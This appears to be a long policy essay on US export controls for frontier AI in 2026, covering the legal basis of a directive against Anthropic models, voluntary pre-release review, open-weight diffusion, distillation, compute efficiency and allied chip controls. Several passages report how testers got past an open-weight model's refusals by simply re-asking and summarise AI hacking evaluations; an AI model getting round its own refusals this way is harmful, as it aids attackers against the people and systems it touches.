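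R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* raises a common objection to controlling software, that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Encryption software had none, but access to a hosted model can be cut off at the developer's servers. In this case, Anthropic shut off two models worldwide within hours. Officials can't shut off a smuggled chip or a leaked weights file in the same way.

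Foreign customers noticed how quickly they lost access to the models. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), expected users to conclude that governments might also treat future models from OpenAI and Google as security risks. His concern was that the government might cut off access, not that the models were unsafe. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the "arbitrary" removal of the best US models from foreign use had made the strategy behind the American AI Exports Program irrelevant.

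The directive may also have done little for cybersecurity. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, argues that the ban missed the actual problem, which is partly that much commercial software has exploitable flaws. CEPA also thinks officials overstated the added risk. Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, although the purpose of Project Glasswing was to find such flaws before attackers do.

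### Whether an answer is an export

Commerce cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to Mondaq, the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for worrying about those services, but there is no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS normally sends is-informed letters about particular buyers and has often used them for chip sales to China.

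The two grounds also have different procedures. Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters do not need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications go through. But the House members had asked about the statute's separate requirement for interagency review and public notice before the Commerce Department identifies an emerging technology.

Both grounds require an export. When somebody in Canada sends Fable 5 a question, only text crosses the border. The directive treated this as an export, despite BIS's advice on cloud computing from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Rozenshtein and Mondaq both take the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover remote use.

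To cover foreign users inside the United States, the government needed the deemed-export rule, which applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question releases the model. Fable's users don't see its weights or design, and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

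The government's best reply involves distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. If a rival can reproduce part of a model from enough of its answers, then providing answers looks more like handing over the technology. The essay rejects this argument by comparing the model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people can hardly read. An engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code.

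The comparison is persuasive about what the regulations cover now, but less so about what they should cover, since Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers copied its models' abilities by systematically questioning them. Loveless defends the government on broader grounds in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export law has always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability it exists to govern. That argument supports controlling the model, but leaves open whether a customer who uses the model has received it.

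Commerce had other options, though none fitted well. The entry for weights controlled only the file, not the service. It was still in the regulations in June 2026, although the essay says BIS had rescinded it a year earlier. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, as it does for Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. BIS could also have used 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list, to publish the technical features that concerned it. Mondaq suggests this for future cases because every developer would then know what was controlled.

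### Answers as controlled information

A narrower theory treats a model's individual answers as the export. US law already controls technical information about weapons under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and information about dual-use goods under the Export Administration Regulations. Neither set of rules depends on who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a usable design for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

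The article reports that Law Reform Institute staff, working with an expert on ITAR classification, asked public models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapons. The institute has understandably not disclosed the categories, and nobody built anything to check that the answers were correct. The tests therefore show that models can produce such information, but not how often they do or how useful it is.

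If a Chinese user obtains a controlled design from a US model, the article argues, the exporter is the company that developed the model and provided access to it, and the user is only the recipient. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. Anthropic's new classifier stops more than 99 per cent of attempts that use one known technique, but under strict liability any controlled answer that gets through could be a violation.

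Both sets of rules exclude published information. The article gives three reasons why this would not always protect developers whose models learned from public material. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. The ITAR exclusion covers only certain channels of publication, such as bookshops and libraries. A private answer to one user is also not itself a publication.

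Classifying each answer is even harder. An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled, and the result depends on the recipient. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, require one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A model has to respond in seconds to someone whose nationality it cannot verify. A model that refused every question touching on a controlled field would be useless for much of engineering, and Chinese competitors would still answer those questions.

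The article recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects, looser ones elsewhere, and some allowance for what foreign models can already do. This would target harmful information more precisely than a ban on all foreign users. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover outputs containing such information. But Commerce did not rely on this theory in June, since the letter restricted the two models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help make.

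Universities and defence firms already use technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access limits and records of who used what. An AI company could use one to control its own staff's access to unreleased models, which may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards.

### Voluntary review and staged release

The government had started to build a way to review models before release. By May 2026, the five major US developers (Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed to let CAISI test their models early, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

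On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
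3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get it early.

A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines before sale. The signed order rules this out by not authorising any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

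Developers soon had reason to treat the process as more than voluntary. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. According to CEPA, the controls on Anthropic had turned voluntary review into required oversight.

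The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The comparison with chip licences holds for some features and fails for others:

| | Export licence for AI chips | Review of frontier models |
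|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | Legal requirement | None, but BIS can impose one by letter |
| What it covers | Chips above published thresholds | Models above a classified threshold for cyber capability |
| Who may receive the item | Recipients that the licence names | At first, partners chosen by the developer and the government |
| Formal decision | Approval, conditions or denial | None required before release |

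The review is most like licensing in its control over who receives a model early. After the export controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5. The main difference is that a chip exporter can read the rule, apply and receive a decision, while a model developer does not know exactly what would lead BIS to send a letter and has no refusal to challenge until a letter arrives.

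Anthropic does not object to licensing itself. In its 12 June statement, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to write the standards. Kessler expects the government to make more rules on releasing frontier models, but told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily increase security.

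The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered frontier model. Conner points out that it is also unclear whether the framework allows developers to share their models with other governments. Anthropic had both US officials and the UK's AI Security Institute test its safeguards before Fable's release.

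## How AI capabilities spread without controlled exports

On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. By August anyone could download them without a US licence.

A capability can reach new users without a licensed shipment when a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer can also copy abilities from a stronger model's answers, a spy can steal weights or methods, and a researcher can take know-how to a new employer. Even without these routes, training a model to a given capability takes less computing power every year, so developers with fewer chips can eventually reach the same capability.

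### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible and disables most of the developer's safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Refusal training stays in the model but is often easy to undo. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

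UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills before the model's weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, and its score depends on how far it gets. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

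Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kimi K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

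These averages understate how useful Kimi K3 could be to an attacker who can keep trying. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Repeated attempts are cheap, since UK AISI estimates that a full-length run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. But the simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. A real company could have noticed the intruder during any of the nine failed attempts.

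For someone without special access, the gap between Kimi K3 and the US models is smaller than the scores suggest. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the testers did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Running the model requires hardware as well as the file, however. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the top on the index Mozilla used.

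Chip controls therefore have only a weak effect on who can run a large open-weight model. Sixty-four of Nvidia's B300 chips have a combined TPP of about 3.5 million, less than a third of the remote-access rule's threshold. The rule also does not apply to companies from most countries.

US export rules exclude published information, so they do little to restrict publication. In any case, almost all of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises in Japanese.

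After Kimi K3's release, the White House suggested it might impose sanctions or ban US companies from using Chinese models. In response, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published an open letter against restrictions on open models, which 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed by the end of that week. A ban would have kept law-abiding American firms from using the models but would not have removed any copies abroad.

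China is better placed to restrict these releases. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports the proposal and says that Moonshot itself removed cyber-related data from the training of its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. It still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the spread of hacking ability but did not stop it.

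### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures how long developers can keep a new capability under their control. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, based on its index of general ability. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared each open-weight model's release date with that of the first closed model to score at least as high. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most of the open-weight models lagged by two to six months. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

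The estimated lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is somewhat longer for hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

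Some of these figures are probably too low, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. CAISI's testing put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

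On average, a frontier capability thus seems to become downloadable within about four to ten months, but the lag can vary widely between skills. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in hacking ability, made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Kimi K3, released three months later, had not matched the best closed models at arbitrary code execution.

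### Distillation

Distillation needs only ordinary access to a model. A developer gives a stronger model, called the teacher, a very large number of questions or tasks, saves its answers, and trains its own model, the student, on them. This takes much less compute than training the teacher did.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train. Today's models are far larger, so that share may be quite different for them.

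In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic made further allegations in a letter to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then accused Moonshot of distilling US models on a large scale to build Kimi K3 and of training it on banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot had not responded when the article appeared in August.

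OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly asked the government to consider restricting open-weight releases linked to unauthorised distillation, although OpenAI also signed the letter against limits on open models. Both companies compete with the developers these restrictions would affect. Even if all the accusations are true, they do not show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own work.

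The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits in the hacking tests. US developers' safeguards block many requests for attack code, so a model distilled from theirs would have few such answers to learn from. If this is right, safeguards on a closed model also limit what others can copy from it.

No standing export rule clearly covers distillation. The directive to Anthropic treated access to a model as an export, but it lasted less than three weeks. Developers usually complain that distillation breaks their terms of service, since it is unclear whether copyright applies. In practice they have to protect themselves by checking who their customers are and closing accounts used to query a model too systematically. A determined copier can open new accounts or go through a middleman. Releasing a model only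 to named partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, gives better protection but excludes most customers.

### Stolen weights and researchers who move

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the current model, with no lag. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. The victim still has its own copy and may not notice the theft.

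According to Belfield, developers in 2024 were well short of the security needed to stop a capable state's spies. A licence requirement does not deter a spy who is already breaking the law. The AI Diffusion Rule included security standards that addressed theft, but BIS has removed them. Stolen weights may spread less widely than published ones, since a government that steals a model has reason to keep it to itself.

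A thief can also take methods, such as training code or a recipe for preparing data. These are even easier to carry, and a researcher who changes jobs may remember enough of them to need no documents. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. A few people moving to a foreign developer could therefore make a real difference, much as A. Q. Khan did when he took centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

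The deemed-export rule limits what a US company's foreign staff may see, but it does not stop them from changing employers. Barnett discusses an international agreement under which inspectors would track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Researchers could avoid this monitoring by moving to a state that refuses to cooperate.

Chip controls affect this route only at a late stage. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher with a promising method still needs a large cluster to find out whether it works at the frontier.

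### Falling compute needs and the arithmetic of delay

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such declines to chips that perform more operations per dollar and better methods that need fewer operations.

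A short formula gives the delay that a shortage of chips causes. Suppose that training a model with a certain capability takes an amount of compute C today, and that better methods divide this amount by g every year. After t years, training takes C ÷ gᵗ. A developer that has only C ÷ k can train the model once gᵗ equals k, so the lag in years is:

t = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute needs fall threefold a year (g = 3), a developer with a tenth of the necessary compute (k = 10) has to wait 2.1 years. With a hundredth (k = 100), it has to wait 4.2 years. These numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast, and they change a great deal with g:

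| Yearly fall in compute needs (g) | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Published estimates cover this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts g at between 2 and 6, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5, giving the most weight to savings in running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

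The highest estimates come from comparing recent models directly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher also work, looked for models that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. It estimated progress at 16× or 60× per year, depending on how it averaged the results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found values from 2× to 400× per year, with a median of about 10×, and called the method quite unreliable.

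The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only the first stage of training and ends in 2023. MIRI's estimate includes the later stages, which have become much more important. Epoch AI thinks that better data, some of it generated by other models, accounts for much of the measured progress. Developers trying to catch up can use all these improvements, so the higher estimates, though based on few models, are probably more relevant to them.

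A single value of g is also too simple. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better methods save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain might be only 20-fold for a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations. The formula therefore makes catching up look too easy for a very small developer. It may make catching up look too hard for a large developer, because it assumes the developer's stock of chips does not grow.

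Chip controls can increase a developer's compute shortfall (k), but they do little to slow the yearly gain in efficiency (g). Halving a developer's chips doubles k and adds ln(2) ÷ ln(g) years to the lag, which is about seven and a half months if g is 3 and less than four months if g is 10. Distillation shortens the lag. If a developer could repeat DistilBERT's 33-fold saving on a frontier model, the gain would equal 3.2 years of progress at g = 3.

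More efficient training methods help leaders as well as followers, so they do not by themselves close the gap between the two. Pilz and colleagues use "access effect" for the fall in the cost of reaching a given performance, and "performance effect" for the rise in the performance a given budget can achieve. If methods become three times as efficient, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can train a better model than before, but so can the leader, which still has ten times as much compute. Large investors in compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first.

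Leading developers also keep buying more chips, so a developer with a fixed stock falls further behind them each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year.

The leader's advantage matters less in tasks where there is little left to improve. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. Similarly, a terrorist who needs help with a particular weapon gains nothing from a model that is better than the task requires.

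### The case for adapting instead

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". Frontier targets concern the most capable models at any given time. Toner thinks chip export controls are fairly realistic for these, because few organisations can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that such models may need. Preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target, because a model that can help a novice to engineer smallpox or hack the power grid remains dangerous after better models appear. Building such a model also takes less compute each year.

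Toner illustrates the problem by imagining that a small nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch enrichment plants and large stocks of uranium. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner's essay replies to a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. Toner would instead treat the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which society prepares for what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power and water operators improve their security. They could lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities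 earlier or by taking limited measures to delay their spread. Toner therefore accepts some controls, provided that governments use the extra time to prepare.

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it. Resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, depends on many separate defences. It also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

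Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls as a modest measure that delays misuse by a few months at most. They worry more about strict nonproliferation, which would require governments to restrict open-weight models and then access to hosted ones, and might lead them to control which research people could publish and where researchers could work.

Their main evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems and could fix the flaws they found. A 2026 incident supports the argument. When Hugging Face was attacked, safeguards in closed frontier models blocked its requests for help, so it used an open-weight GLM model for its defence instead, according to @IT.

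Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker seeking biological weapons still has to obtain materials and equipment and master practical skills. Governments can intervene at each of these steps without restricting AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience is politically difficult because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they consider the US government bad at all of this. Restricting a few companies takes only an order from the president, so the government may choose that policy even if it works less well.

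### Harms that leave too little time

Resilience also works only if a defence exists and people can put it in place in time. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this is true in every field, because some, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour attackers even if defenders have the better model. They want governments to watch for capabilities that favour attackers and prepare ways to restrict them before they spread. Defences may also come too late, since a vaccine can take years to develop and distribute and open-weight models currently trail the frontier by only months.

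Toner concedes much of this. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, adaptation may not prevent a catastrophe. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no buffer, because attackers would already have the weights.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn in *Sovereign by necessity?* that frontier models may be finding cybersecurity vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. But the AI-assisted attacks seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses that organisations can fix now, such as default passwords and outdated software.

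Barnett favours much tighter restrictions, arguing that governments should prevent anyone from training models that could cause a catastrophe or help build others that could. Once such a model exists, Barnett argues, no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy, and policing the model's use would mean monitoring even small computing clusters. Barnett therefore describes an international ban on training runs above a set amount of compute, with AI chips kept in monitored data centres and limits on research that would make training more efficient.

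This goes far beyond export controls and includes the kind of control over research that Kapoor and Narayanan fear. It limits research because, if compute needs kept falling threefold a year, a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to 10²⁵ within about two years to keep the same capability out of reach.

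## Why other states join, resist or build their own

US firms design most of the world's AI chips, but making them takes machines from the Netherlands and Japan, memory from South Korea and factories in Taiwan. If these suppliers sold freely to China, US controls would mainly cost US firms their sales. In December 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said she had to make sure that China "can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans", according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey of allied export laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

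### What the four suppliers can restrict

BIS relies on foreign governments to enforce its rules abroad, although on paper the United States hardly needs their consent. In December 2024, BIS widened its foreign direct product rule to cover foreign chipmaking machines that contain any US chip. It counts a chip as American if US machines helped to make it, which according to CSIS describes effectively every chip on earth. But a US official had already admitted in 2022 that unilateral controls would lose their effect over time if other countries did not join.

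Allied export laws grew out of agreements on weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms, and those agreements are slow to change. Adding an item to the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, can take three years and requires the consent of every member, including Russia. The Arrangement's founding document also rules out controls aimed at a particular state.

Each of the four governments can nevertheless restrict chips and chipmaking equipment under its own law. The Netherlands used an article of EU law that allows national controls for public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade act. But they lack most of the other US tools. None has an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or uses its export controls to bar its citizens from helping advanced chip factories in China. As of early 2025, none had publicly blacklisted Chinese AI and chip firms as the United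 States had. Taiwan began to do so that June, when it added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its control list.

| Supplier | Main contribution | Restrictions on China |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | No sales of the most advanced machines since 2019; licences for many older ones since 2023 and 2024 |
| Japan | Other chipmaking equipment | Licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 |
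| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | No matching controls by early 2025; the US applied its own rule to Korean memory in December 2024 |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the chips | Limits on helping China's chip industry; partial China-wide controls on advanced chips |

Chinese firms stockpiled chipmaking equipment during the delay between US and allied controls. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls five months after the US rules of October 2022 and took several more months to apply them. China's imports of the equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, with most coming from the Netherlands and Japan. Since both governments acted under powers they already had, CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain the delay.

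### The dispute over Dutch machines

The Netherlands has followed the United States furthest of any supplier, and now resists it most openly. In 2019, under heavy US pressure, it stopped ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Chinese chipmakers turned to the older deep ultraviolet machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that they bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. They can make advanced chips on these machines by exposing each wafer several times, but at a higher cost and with more defects.

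In October 2023 the United States unilaterally restricted exports of two of the older Dutch chipmaking machines, on the grounds that they contained American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty. In response, the government took back control of licensing in September 2024 by copying the US wording into Dutch rules, as tportal's Croatian article *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* describes.

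The MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026, would go much further. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match US restrictions on Chinese chipmakers, after which BIS could impose its own. It would also end the servicing of machines already in China. This may be more effective than blocking new sales, because China's main memory-chip makers have already stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, while unmaintained machines start to produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. Critics reply that Chinese engineers would take the machines apart and learn to copy them.

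In November the Dutch government called the proposed US MATCH Act's reach into its territory "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). China accounted for a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and the company expects a full servicing ban to cut its total revenue by about 15 per cent. Critics in Europe point out that Nvidia is allowed to sell advanced chips to China if it gives the US government a quarter of the proceeds. This arrangement makes it harder for Washington to ask allies to give up similar sales for the sake of security. In early December, congressional leaders planned to add a bill on chipmaking equipment, apparently the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill.

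### What a state gets for accepting limits

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states three things in return for giving up the bomb: help with nuclear energy, a promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbours would not get the bomb either. US controls on AI offer a version of the first. A state that satisfies Washington can buy chips, but Washington negotiates the terms with each government separately and can change them. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for chips and a planned five-gigawatt AI campus.

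Export controls on frontier AI come with no equivalent of the disarmament promise in nuclear nonproliferation. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). States also get no assurance about their neighbours, since no inspectorate checks what AI models other states train.

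States can also compare the US offer with China's. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Xi also promised training programmes for developing countries and presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model without accepting inspections. In the nuclear case, by contrast, Washington and Moscow came to demand much the same safeguards, so buyers gained little by switching suppliers.

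### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield has proposed the fullest AI counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, member states would export large numbers of state-of-the-art AI chips only to countries that comply with the safety rules of a new International AI Agency. This follows Article III of the treaty, which makes nuclear supplies conditional on IAEA safeguards.

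A country that wanted the chips would have to regulate frontier AI at home. Its developers would have to notify the government of large training runs, assess the risks, protect their model weights and submit their models to independent tests. The agency would set common standards and help check that each government enforced them. A country that did not comply could not build up large amounts of computing power, but it could reapply once it did.

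Belfield thinks that the supplier states would have their own reasons to take part. Having imposed costs on their own developers, they would not want to equip a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies with lax rules as a tax haven attracts them with low taxes. Other states would join to keep their supply of chips. The agreement would develop in four phases:

1. Suppliers set up a registry of advanced chips. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
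2. Members add a chain of custody and random audits.
3. Members require security features in the chips. These could verify location, limit how fast chips exchange data, or block a large training run until several parties approve it.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that stay outside the agency's system.

The first three phases would improve export controls even if nobody agreed on the fourth, so governments can start without committing to the whole plan. Some of the hardware would also give suppliers options between approving and refusing a sale. A supplier could sell chips with slow connections, which are hard to combine into a training cluster, to a country it would not trust with ordinary chips.

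Belfield concedes three objections. The first is that refusing chips to a state encourages it to smuggle them, find ways of training with less compute or build its own industry. Belfield answered in 2024 that existing controls already created these incentives and that diversion was small. Diversion no longer looks small, since Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

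The second objection is that the agreement would divide states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those not allowed to, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Belfield expects large buyers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE, to resent it. The agreement would be fairer than the treaty in one respect, because a country could qualify by changing its laws, whereas no country can become a recognised nuclear-weapon state after 1967. But the suppliers would write most of the standards, and countries outside the agreement could not withhold chips from them.

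China might also see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that the agreement would at least give China a way to get restrictions lifted, which the 2024 controls did not. But Belfield also expects the agency to begin as a group of US allies, so China would have to accept inspectors it had no part in choosing. It has less reason to do so now that US officials review H200 sales to Chinese companies case by case, without considering how China regulates AI.

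The US chip controls have stayed in place, as Belfield predicted they would because both parties supported them. But the US government has changed their terms so often that a foreign government could reasonably doubt both the reward for joining and the penalty for refusing. An inspectorate would also take time to build. The IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for comprehensive inspections.

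### Resentment of the tiers and the June cut-off

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 showed governments where Washington ranked them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were in the middle tier with Poland, despite their strong support for US security policy after Russia invaded Ukraine. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggests that an unstated criterion was whether a country's re-export controls were as strict as American ones.

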